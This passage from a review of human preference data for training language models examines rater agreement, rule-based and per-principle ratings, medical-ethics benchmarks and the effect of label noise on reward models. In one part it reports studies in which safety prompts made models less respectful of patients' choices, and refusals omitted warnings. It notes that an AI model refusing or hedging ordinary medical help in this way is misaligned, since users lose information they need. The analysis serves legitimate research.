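| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate ratings did better than overall judgements in all six comparisons, but Ji and colleagues also changed the training method, using ordinary RLHF for the overall judgements and Safe RLHF for the separate ratings. The gain may have come from better labels, the method or both. The team could have isolated the effect of the labels by combining each pair of separate ratings into one choice by a fixed rule and training on those choices with ordinary RLHF.

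Before labeling each response, the raters also saw a safety label and reasoning from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. GPT-4 then inspected a fifth of the finished labels and sent back any batch in which fewer than 80% passed. Ji and colleagues say that combining people and AI made the labels much more consistent, but the raters may have agreed with one another only because they relied too heavily on GPT-4's labels.

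### Specific rules about harm

DeepMind used narrower questions for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have a body. The starting model seldom produced harmful language unless users provoked it, so the researchers had few failures to learn from. They based the rules on earlier research on harmful language, including classifications of online abuse and studies of subtle prejudice, and kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand without further context.

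Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules improved agreement between raters. Raters held 1,078 conversations with the model and tried to make it misbehave. About half tried to make it break one particular rule, and the rest tried to elicit any kind of harm. Other raters then checked the conversations, and two people independently judged each rule. The team combined these answers into one label, which recorded whether the model had broken any specific rule about harm, and compared it with the answers to a general question about whether the model had said anything harmful.

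Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the combined label and 0.37 for the general question. Their 95% confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, don't overlap. This is the clearest measured benefit of specific criteria described here, but part of it may come from how the labels were built. Each rater checked at most five rules per conversation, and at least eleven rules were about harm, so the combined label probably pooled several people's answers, while each answer to the general question came from one person. The number of violations may also have differed between the two labels, which affects alpha.

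Specific rules also miss whatever their designers didn't think of. When raters tried to elicit any kind of harm, they found at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered, about 3% of the total. Raters who tried to make the model break a particular rule were better at finding violations of it. These included financial advice, which people seldom thought to elicit even when it was on their list of examples. A developer can use specific rules for most of the ratings and a general question to discover which rules are missing.

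Rules also helped the model that learned from the ratings. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier that received the text of the rule it was checking and another that predicted whether a conversation broke any rule. They measured how often each gave a conversation with a violation a higher risk score than one without, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier with the rules reached 85% and the general one 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Both classifiers learned from the same ratings, so the difference shows the value of telling the classifier which rule to check, but not whether rules made the ratings themselves more accurate.

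Sparrow's rule on medical advice shows how a rule can settle a conflict before the rater sees it. The model must not offer medical advice and should suggest a doctor instead, though it may discuss general questions about medicine. Referring the woman to her doctor follows the rule, while giving her the instructions breaks it. Raters could disagree about the explanation, since "doctors usually lower the dose in steps" is general information that she might treat as advice. Glaese and colleagues count it as correct when Sparrow declines a medical question that would break the rule. They wrote the rules on medical, legal and financial advice with a lawyer employed by the company, and a rule that protects a company from liability may not be the best rule for protecting patients.

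Breaking the judgement into rules doesn't remove the need for weights either. Sparrow's training reward added the score for raters' overall preferences to an unweighted average of the rule scores, so the rule against threats had the same weight as the rule against medical advice.

Rules for single conversations also can't cover all of justice. A chatbot could follow the rule against stereotypes in every answer and still hardly ever mention women when people ask about notable scientists. On one test of social bias, Sparrow's score on ambiguous questions rose from 0.05 to 0.10 during reinforcement learning, where zero means balanced answers and one means always favouring the stereotype. A rater comparing two answers to the woman on antidepressants can't see whether the chatbot gives other patients worse advice, so the developer has to check that across many answers.

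### Criteria written for each prompt

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses criteria specific to each conversation. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria and assigned each between −10 and +10 points. A language model then checks which criteria a response meets and adds up the points.

For the woman's question, a physician might award 8 points for warning about withdrawal symptoms, 6 for telling her to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before changing anything, and 6 for explaining that doctors lower the dose gradually. The physician might subtract 10 for telling her to stop at once. The explanation would earn all 20 points, the referral 6 and the instructions −2. A rater or a model can check a response against these criteria without deciding how much beneficence matters compared with non-maleficence, because the physician decided that when choosing the point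 values. A physician who cared more about autonomy might add points for acknowledging her right to stop.

HealthBench tests models, so its scores don't show whether such criteria would help people choose between responses. A similar test, *PrinciplismQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), provides some evidence on agreement between graders. It uses 1,466 cases from a medical ethics journal and lists the points that a good answer to each should cover, about four per case. An answer gets a full mark, half a mark or nothing for each point. Three clinical experts independently graded 480 answers this way, and the intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.67. Even with a list of what to look for, the experts disagreed about how well an answer had covered it. The study had no comparison group grading without the list, so the list may still have improved agreement.

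These criteria are also the most expensive to prepare, because an expert has to consider every prompt. A developer could reserve them for prompts where a mistake would be dangerous and use general rules elsewhere. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that fields such as medicine need experts, as well as labels beyond their general harm categories.

### How far doctors agree when principles conflict

The principles would be attractive criteria for raters if they led trained people to the same answers. In *The Four Principles* (2012), Katie Page tested the related question of whether the importance people give each principle predicts their decisions. Doctors and language models both answered ethical questions in *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* (Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues, 2024), *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu,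 Carr and colleagues, 2025), and work by Chandak and colleagues. Hong and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each tested only models and used people to check the scoring. None of these studies tested preference raters.

| Study | Who answered | Task | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | People, no models | Weigh the principles, then judge four dilemmas | Not applicable |
| Soffer and colleagues | 12 physicians and 3 models | Multiple-choice ethics questions | 55.9% raw agreement |
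| Mugu and colleagues | 5 physicians and 3 models | 44 yes-or-no cases about autonomy | Fleiss' kappa 0.77 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 25 physicians and 12 models | 50 dilemmas with two options | Fleiss' kappa 0.244 |
| Hong and colleagues | 24 models | Ethics questions and cases | ICC 0.67 between three experts grading answers |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 models in the main test | 800 ethics questions and dilemmas | Rank correlation 0.79 between three people scoring answers |

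Agreement among the physicians ranges from substantial to very little, largely because the researchers chose different kinds of questions. Many of Mugu and colleagues' cases have an answer in law or professional practice. In one, a teacher brings a nine-year-old with a broken elbow to hospital, and the physicians must say whether a surgeon can go ahead with a non-urgent operation. The surgeon needs a parent's consent, which a doctor can know without weighing any principles. Chandak and colleagues, by contrast, kept only cases in which neither option was better on every principle. In 24 of their 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of the physicians' votes.

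Soffer and colleagues had language models write questions that were meant to be ambiguous. The physicians rated the questions as only moderately complex, yet agreed on little more than half of them. This raw figure can't be compared directly with the kappas. Soffer and colleagues traced many disagreements to reasoning that named several principles without saying how to balance them, as one would expect from Clouser and Gert's objection. Other disagreements arose when someone applied a principle without considering the details of the case.

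The models agreed with one another 76.8% of the time, and Soffer and colleagues suggest that this consistency could make them useful consultants on ethical questions. Mugu and colleagues' results are evidence against this. Their three models agreed with one another (kappa 0.73) almost as well as the physicians did, but the models' agreement with the physicians' majority view ranged from 0 to 0.32. Repeatedly revising the prompts raised this to between 0.73 and 0.82, but the researchers measured the improvement on the same 44 cases they had used to revise the prompts, so the models might do worse on new ones.

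### Whether people use the weights they state

Page's results suggest that a developer who tried to avoid these disagreements by asking raters how much each principle matters to them, and calculating their choices from the answers, would often get the choices wrong. Her participants compared the principles in pairs, and she used a standard method from decision research to turn the comparisons into weights. On average they gave non-maleficence the most weight, but their weights did not predict how they judged the four dilemmas or what they said they would do.

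A *prima facie* duty has no fixed weight, so someone who applies the principles well may give autonomy great weight when a patient refuses surgery and less when a patient might infect others. Page's finding could mean that people don't use the principles, but it is a stronger argument against using one set of weights for every case than against the principles themselves.

Chandak and colleagues worked in the opposite direction and estimated weights from decisions. For each option in a dilemma, they recorded whether it promoted a principle (+1), violated it (−1) or left it unaffected (0). They then fitted this formula to the choices:

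log-odds of choosing option 1 = wA × ΔA + wB × ΔB + wN × ΔN + wJ × ΔJ

Each Δ is the difference between the two options on one principle, and each w is the weight that best fits the choices. If detaining a psychiatric patient promotes beneficence and letting him leave violates it, Δ is 2, so a weight of 0.5 multiplies the odds of detaining him by exp(1), or about 2.7.

When Chandak and colleagues converted the whole panel's weights into shares, autonomy had the largest, at 43.7%. This fits Mugu and colleagues' remark that autonomy often takes precedence in practice, and contrasts with the stated preference for non-maleficence in Page's study. Page's study and Chandak's involved different people and cases, so the contrast may not come from the difference between stated and revealed weights. For 14 of the 25 physicians, the data could not rule out equal weights on all four principles, partly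 because each physician made only 50 choices.

The estimates also depend on who decides which principles an option promotes. Eight other physicians repeated those judgements for all 50 cases, with two or three judging each case. Pairs of physicians gave the same label 59.0% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.527). They rarely contradicted each other outright; in 83% of disagreements, one thought the option affected a principle and the other thought it made no difference. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the models' weights with the new labels, the most important principle changed for 6 of the 12 models.

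If a developer asks for separate ratings for each principle, raters will disagree about whether a response affects beneficence at all, even before they consider how much beneficence should count. A few worked examples for each principle might reduce this disagreement. The developer should also ask raters which response they prefer overall. When a rater's overall choice conflicts with her separate ratings, she may have made a mistake, or the ratings may have missed something she cared about.

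An AI rater would hide these disagreements. Chandak and colleagues asked each model about each dilemma ten times. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. A developer who asked one model ten times would usually get a near-unanimous answer to a question that splits doctors almost evenly.

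### What the benchmarks of models measure

PrinciplismQA and MedConstBench both score models on beneficence, with opposite results. In PrinciplismQA, Hong and colleagues conclude that models struggle most with beneficence, especially in practical cases, but their table shows the weakness in the multiple-choice questions about ethical knowledge. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 51% on beneficence and 80% on autonomy in the knowledge questions, but 72% and 71% in the practical cases. In MedConstBench, models scored highest on beneficence, averaging 1.89 out of 2 on clinical dilemmas before the researchers added any ethical guidance.

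The two teams ask different kinds of questions and define beneficence differently. Yang and colleagues ask whether an answer tries to promote people's welfare, gives practical advice and supports it with evidence. Hong and colleagues' definition includes whether a model improves patients' health and makes health workers more efficient. A rater given only the word "beneficence" could reasonably have either definition in mind.

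MedConstBench also tests instructions that favour one principle. Yang and colleagues gave ten models the same dilemmas with no ethical guidance and with three written policies, one of them a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". Nine other models scored each answer. On the clinical dilemmas, the safety prompt raised the non-maleficence scores of only five of the ten models and lowered the autonomy scores of eight. Most of the changes were small, but they suggest that telling a model to avoid harm can make it less respectful of patients' choices without reliably making it safer.

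Human raters might respond differently to the same instruction. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to judge the same pairs on which response is "better", on "helpful" and "harmless", or on beneficence and non-maleficence with written definitions. Some pairs should include a refusal that omits an important warning and a fuller answer that a physician has checked. If raters told to avoid harm chose the refusal more often, the instruction would have made their ratings worse at avoiding harm.

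## Studies of disagreement among lay and expert raters

Schaekermann and colleagues' experiments on discussion suggested that the remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, attributes disagreement to the material, the task and the raters themselves. It also distinguishes systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, from random variation. To choose a remedy, a developer needs to divide the causes more finely, into five.

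### Five causes and how to tell them apart

Suppose two raters compare responses to the woman who wants to stop her antidepressant. One prefers the response that explains how doctors lower the dose, and the other prefers the response that only refers her to her doctor. The second rater may have skimmed the explanation and missed its advice to see a doctor first. Unclear instructions may have led her to think she was being asked about legal risk to the developer. She may have no settled view and may choose differently next week. She may not know that doctors lower the dose in steps. Or she may understand all of this and believe that chatbots should leave medication advice to doctors.

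| Cause | Change that could help | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | More time, shorter shifts, a second look | The rater corrects the choice herself when she sees the pair again |
| Unclear task | Clearer wording, worked examples, more detail about the user | Raters describe the question differently, and agree more once the developer rewrites it |
| Unstable preference | A "no preference" option, narrower questions | The same rater changes her choice on a repeated pair and can point to no error |
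| Difference in knowledge | Sources, or raters with the relevant training | Raters move towards the gold label after reading the same source |
| Difference in values | A deliberate decision about whose views to collect and how to use them | Raters agree on the facts and the question, repeat their choices later, and still differ |

A developer can attribute disagreement to a difference in values only after ruling out the other four causes. This requires repeated pairs, rater identities and some record of how raters understood the question, and preference datasets seldom contain all three. The causes also interact. A vague question about which response is "safer" lets raters answer according to their own values, so an unclear task can make a difference in values look larger than it is.

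### Disagreement about ordinary chatbot responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to classify disagreements over preference data. The researchers obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five people scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers also restored the HelpSteer2 pairs with the most disagreement, which the public version had left out.

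"Diverging Preferences" calls a pair of responses diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to each, often more than one.

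| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

Two other causes, also related to refusals, each accounted for 5% or less. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than rater error, contrary to the usual assumption in reward modelling that dissent is noise.

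Some of their categories are better classed as unclear tasks. For example, one response to a question about Schrödinger's cat may assume some knowledge of physics while another assumes none. Raters can't know which suits the user, so they may disagree only because they imagine different users. A sentence describing the user might resolve the disagreement. The same applies to differences in length, as when one response to a question about necklaces has 356 words and the other has 53.

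The high share of diverging pairs is weak evidence against noise, because occasional mistakes can also produce it. Suppose four raters judge every pair, all of them prefer response A, and each picks B by mistake 10% of the time. They will then disagree on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). Strong preferences in opposite directions are harder to explain as mistakes, and the researchers found these in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

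Their reading of the pairs has a similar weakness, because a reader who sees a long response beside a short one can always suggest length as the reason for a disagreement, even if one rater was clicking at random. The categories aren't arbitrary, since three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). But showing raters the same pairs again would have revealed whether those who preferred the short response did so consistently. The zeros for HelpSteer2 in the last two rows show that the shares depend on the prompts, so a developer can't assume the same shares for its own data.

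### Safety ratings across demographic groups

Three to five raters per item are too few to show whether groups of people see a response differently. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents far more ratings per conversation, for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the part it describes in most detail, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. The team recruited similar numbers of raters from three age groups and from four racial or ethnic groups. A second part covers 990 conversations, each rated 60 to 70 times by raters in India and the United States.

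Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Among the remaining 104, racial and ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed, but the ranking depended on the statistic. Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while White raters had the largest share choosing their group's most popular answer. Multiracial raters, of whom there were only 13, had the smallest share.

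To find out whether two groups of raters hold different views, researchers have to compare the groups' answers directly and check that the gap is larger than it would be if raters were assigned to groups at random. Agreement within each group doesn't show this, because two groups can each have 80% internal agreement and still give the same answers.

If such a gap exists, it can change labels. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another would call a conversation unsafe. By majority vote, a panel of five from the first group will call it unsafe 94% of the time, and a panel of five from the second group 32%. A developer that recruits mostly from one group would see high agreement and no sign that others disagree.

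*PluriHarms* (2026) describes a later dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. Both the content of the prompt and the characteristics of the rater influenced the ratings, and models that accounted for the individual rater predicted them better than models that assumed a consensus. This supports the idea that people hold somewhat stable views about harm, because a rater's characteristics would not predict purely random ratings.

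The groups in such studies are rough proxies. Aroyo and colleagues, for example, use age, race and gender to stand in for social experience, which is difficult to measure directly. Two groups might also disagree because they know different things, as when one recognises a coded insult that the other has never heard. Explaining the insult could then bring their ratings closer together, and a developer that treated the disagreement as a conflict of values would miss this simple fix.

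### Ratings that change when the question is repeated

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many ratings express a preference at all, and they extend this criticism to studies of legitimate disagreement. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some had no opinion and replied to be cooperative. Psychologists later showed that people also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

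The team looked for both patterns in *PluriHarms* and in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot responses scored out of 100. They searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and they counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

In PRISM they found 136 such cases. In about half of them, the person rated two different responses to the same prompt, which may have deserved different scores. When the team required the same prompt, response and model, 44 cases remained. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of these. In one, a person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, they thought the rater formed a view on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed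 balanced the first time and evasive the second.

All 44 cases were included because their scores had changed, so they cannot show how often people change their ratings. Sorting the cases into types also depends partly on the researchers' judgement of the material. If researchers assume that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, they will classify every changed rating of a greeting as a missing preference, including changes caused by misclicks.

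*PluriHarms* had no repeated prompts, so the team compared pairs of prompts that asked for nearly the same thing in different words. Across three such pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The percentage could be quite different for other prompts, because there were only three pairs and a single researcher judged them equivalent. Rewording can also confuse a rater who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor, in which case the difference in scores would come from a lack of knowledge.

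### Does removing inconsistent raters remove noise or a point of view?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. They conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive.

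However, the filter did not test whether people repeated their ratings. It grouped the prompts into themes such as self-harm and measured how much each person's scores varied across different prompts within a theme:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the same person's scores

A value near 1 means a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it may also mean the person distinguishes carefully between prompts.

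Five prompts about self-harm might range from a parent's question about warning signs to a request for detailed instructions. A rater who finds the whole subject dangerous might score them 95, 95, 90, 95 and 90, while another rater might give 10, 30, 60, 90 and 95. The variances are 6 and 1,096. If both raters' scores have a variance of about 1,000 across random prompts, their inconsistency values are 0.006 and 1.1. The filter keeps the first rater and drops the second, who may have read the prompts more closely. It would also tend to keep people who give high harm scores, which could explain some of the 13-point gap.

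The researchers' statistical model supports the same conclusion. Themes accounted for about half of the variation in inconsistency that the model divided among themes, raters and unexplained differences, while raters accounted for only about a ninth. Some themes probably contain prompts that differ more in how harmful they are, and removing raters can't correct for that.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The simulation repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labeled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the effects of these opposite filters, since 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the combined count of 28 is 18.6% of about 150. The comparison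 also needs a control that removes half the raters at random, because verdicts on closely divided prompts can change whenever the pool of raters shrinks.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, race, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures barely predicted which of 97 raters were inconsistent. This gives some reassurance that the filter wouldn't exclude a demographic group. But people can share a view without sharing a demographic profile, and the raters whom the filter removes see less harm. The filter may remove the views of people who judge prompts case by case along with careless ratings, and we can't tell from the published analysis how much of each it removes.

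Filtering raters by how consistently they answer repeated items would be much easier to defend. The researchers suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items again, at least 20 items later, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could then compare the average harm scores of the raters it keeps with those of the raters it drops. If the dropped raters are much more lenient but changed their answers only on borderline prompts, removing them would probably discard a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether any such filter improves the trained model.

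### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Experts might disagree less than the public because they share training and know the subject. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, addiction and ADHD, varying the problem's severity and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

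The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scoring rules and practising together. Each then scored every response alone, without knowing which model wrote it, on eight qualities from 1 to 5, where 5 was always best. The table shows how reliable a single psychiatrist's scores were, how reliable the average of all three was, and each psychiatrist's mean score.

| Quality | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
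|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
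| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every single-rater figure is below 0.40, which is poor by the guideline the researchers used. Jafari and colleagues also report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, but in their table, responses about hallucinations had a slightly higher average deviation (0.602 points) than those about suicidal thoughts (0.598) or self-harm (0.566). ADHD had the lowest, at 0.461. The topic averages therefore differ by at most about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, although the six most disputed individual responses all concerned suicide or self-harm.

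In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Rater B worried that a safe but cold response would make a person close the chat and not seek help again. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. On boundaries, A was satisfied if a response recommended professional help without claiming to be therapy, but C gave high marks only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 to which A had given a 4.

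### Would better measurement have helped?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that better measurement could not resolve their differences. They are right that at least some of the disagreement was systematic, because random error can't explain C's scores for boundaries. But the study could have measured the rest of the disagreement better in several ways.

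The scoring rules for boundaries combined two questions. A 4 required "a clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care when needed, while a 2 meant that the response had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment. A response that recommended professional help, made no diagnosis and didn't mention being an AI fitted neither description, so rater A could reasonably give it a 4 and rater C a 2. If the psychiatrists had answered separately whether the response said it was an AI and whether it recommended professional help, they would probably have agreed on both. They could still have disagreed about how much the AI statement matters, but the data would have shown that this was the point of disagreement.

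Another problem is that Jafari and colleagues read the harm scale backwards. Under the scoring rules, a 5 meant no foreseeable harm, so C saw the least danger in the responses and B the most. The paper treats C's high scores as a sign that C found the responses more harmful, and presents this as part of C's coherent outlook. If C also misread the scale, some of the measured disagreement came from that mistake. If C used it correctly, the paper's account of C's outlook needs revision.

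The study also has no repeated ratings, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't separate a psychiatrist's stable opinions from her momentary ones. Across all eight qualities, differences between responses explained about 27% of the variation in scores. The other 73% combined lasting differences between the psychiatrists with random variation. If each psychiatrist's scores had a reliability of 0.9 when she rated the same responses again, random variation would make up 10% of the total and lasting differences 63%. If the reliability were 0.4, random variation would make up 60% and lasting differences 13%, and clearer questions or an average of several ratings could help a great deal.

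The interviews also don't establish whether the psychiatrists' approaches explain their disagreement. The psychiatrists described their approaches after they had finished rating, and Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed how easily people give sincere reasons for choices they never made. Because there was only one psychiatrist for each approach, differences between the approaches also can't be separated from differences between the three individuals. Asking psychiatrists to describe their approach before they rate, as Jafari and colleagues recommend for future studies, would be a stronger test, especially with several psychiatrists for each approach.

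Some of the low reliability may not matter for preference data, because raters who differ in strictness can still choose the same response when they compare two. Suppose one rater always gives a 4 and another always gives a 2. Their average squared difference is 4, compared with 2 for two scores drawn at random from the combined pool, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 4/2, or −1. But neither rater has ranked any response above another, so they haven't disagreed about which is better. The alpha of −0.20 for boundaries probably reflects a difference in strictness, not opposite rankings. Four models answered each message, so researchers could turn the published scores into 540 pairs of responses and check how often the psychiatrists preferred different ones.

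Jafari and colleagues reasonably object that if the psychiatrists had calibrated further by talking until they agreed, their scores might have measured conformity. But researchers can split a question or describe the user more fully without asking raters to give up their convictions. Rater B said that two psychiatrists might imagine different people behind the same message. A few lines about the user's age, history and support at home would remove that reason for disagreeing, though real chatbots often have to respond without such details.

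### Why other clinicians agreed more, or even less

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) obtained very different results in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*. Five clinicians judged 252 chatbot responses to questions about diabetic kidney disease and agreed closely on which were safe, with a kappa of 0.854. The majority called 12% of responses unsafe. If each clinician also called about 12% unsafe, two of them would have agreed on roughly 97% of responses.

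*The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients* (Gerhardinger, Straub et al., 2026) found almost no agreement among eight emergency clinicians who rated answers to 15 common questions, such as when to go to hospital. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from −0.180 for clarity to 0.054 for length and detail.

| | Psychiatry | Kidney disease | Emergency care |
|---|---|---|---|
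| Raters | 3, chosen for different approaches | 5, with similar expertise | 8 |
| What they judged | 360 single responses | 252 single responses | 15 sets of three responses |
| Preparation | 90 minutes, including practice | 90 minutes, then practice on 30 responses and discussion | None described |
| Reference answer | None | Essential points and serious errors for each question | None described |
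| Safety judgement | Two five-point scales | Safe or potentially unsafe | None |
| ICC for empathy | 0.204 | 0.552 | −0.175 |

The gap between the first two studies probably has more to do with the reference answers than with training time. Both panels had 90-minute training sessions, although the kidney panel did more practice afterwards. Before rating began, Yu and colleagues used clinical guidelines to list what each response should contain and which errors or omissions would be serious. A clinician who read that a patient should drink no more than 800 millilitres a day could check whether the response had asked about heart failure or dialysis. The psychiatrists had no such list for a message from someone hinting at suicide, and writing one would be difficult. Jafari and colleagues report kappas from 0.20 to 0.78 for psychiatrists who diagnosed the same patients in field trials of their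 profession's diagnostic manual.

The best evidence that narrower questions help comes from comparing measures within the kidney study. The same five people judged the same responses on each measure, so neither the subject nor the choice of raters can explain the differences in agreement. The single-rater ICC was 0.850 for a four-item check of whether a response named its author, sources, funding and date, 0.678 for a general quality score, and 0.552 for empathy, the lowest.

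Neither study had a reference answer for empathy, yet the kidney clinicians agreed on it much more than the psychiatrists did. One possible reason is that Jafari's team deliberately chose psychiatrists with different outlooks. Another is that the chatbots in the kidney study differed in empathy, with median scores from 3.4 for DeepSeek to 4.6 for Gemini. An ICC rises when responses vary more, even if raters are no more careful.

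The emergency study shows the reverse effect. For each question, each clinician rated the three models' answers as a group, giving one score each for completeness, empathy, clarity and length. This averaged out differences between the models and left only 15 items that may have been about equally good. For clarity, 79% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", even though the ICC was below zero. Gerhardinger and colleagues rightly advise caution about figures based on so few raters and such a coarse scale.

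Reference answers raise agreement partly because someone has settled the disputed points in advance. A reference answer for psychiatry could state that every response must remind the user that it comes from an AI. All three psychiatrists could then agree on whether a response did so, but psychiatrist A's view that a referral is enough would no longer appear in the ratings.

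## Training experiments on label errors and written reasons

Checking a source or paying a fifth rater costs money, which is worthwhile for a developer only if the trained model improves. Some researchers have tested whether label quality affects the model by deliberately adding errors to labels, and others by correcting existing errors. A few have also trained models on raters' written reasons for their choices.

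### How random errors shrink the reward

Suppose a share p of careful raters would prefer response A to response B, and a fraction e of all choices get reversed by accident, whichever response the rater meant to pick. The recorded votes for A are the A votes that survive plus the B votes that flip:

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 80% and e is 20%, A's observed share is 68%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards equals the natural logarithm of the odds in A's favour. Reversing a fifth of the labels therefore reduces the gap by almost half, from ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75.

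| Careful raters who prefer A | Recorded share with 20% reversed | Reward gap without errors | Reward gap with 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

As long as e stays below 50%, random errors never change which response is ahead, but they shrink the gap most when the preference is clearest. The gap in the bottom row is 23 times the gap in the top row without errors, but only 11 times with them. A reward model trained on such labels would still rank a correct warning about honey above a dangerous falsehood, but would underestimate how much worse the falsehood is than a slightly clumsy sentence.

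More data can make up for errors of this kind. When two responses are closely matched, identifying the preferred one takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many ratings as it would without errors, or 2.8 times as many when e is 20%. A developer who knows e can also solve the formula for p and recover the original 80%. Neither method corrects a mistake that most raters share.

### Reversing labels on purpose

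Wu, whose raters defended choices they had not made, also tested how reversed labels affect reward models. Wu took Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs and reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Wu then trained two models on each version, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Production reward models are usually several times larger than either.

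The main measure was the margin, the average amount by which a model scored the preferred response above the rejected one. On a curve fitted to the results, DeBERTa's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and Gemma's when 32.6% were. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked as the raters had, changed little. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Its accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

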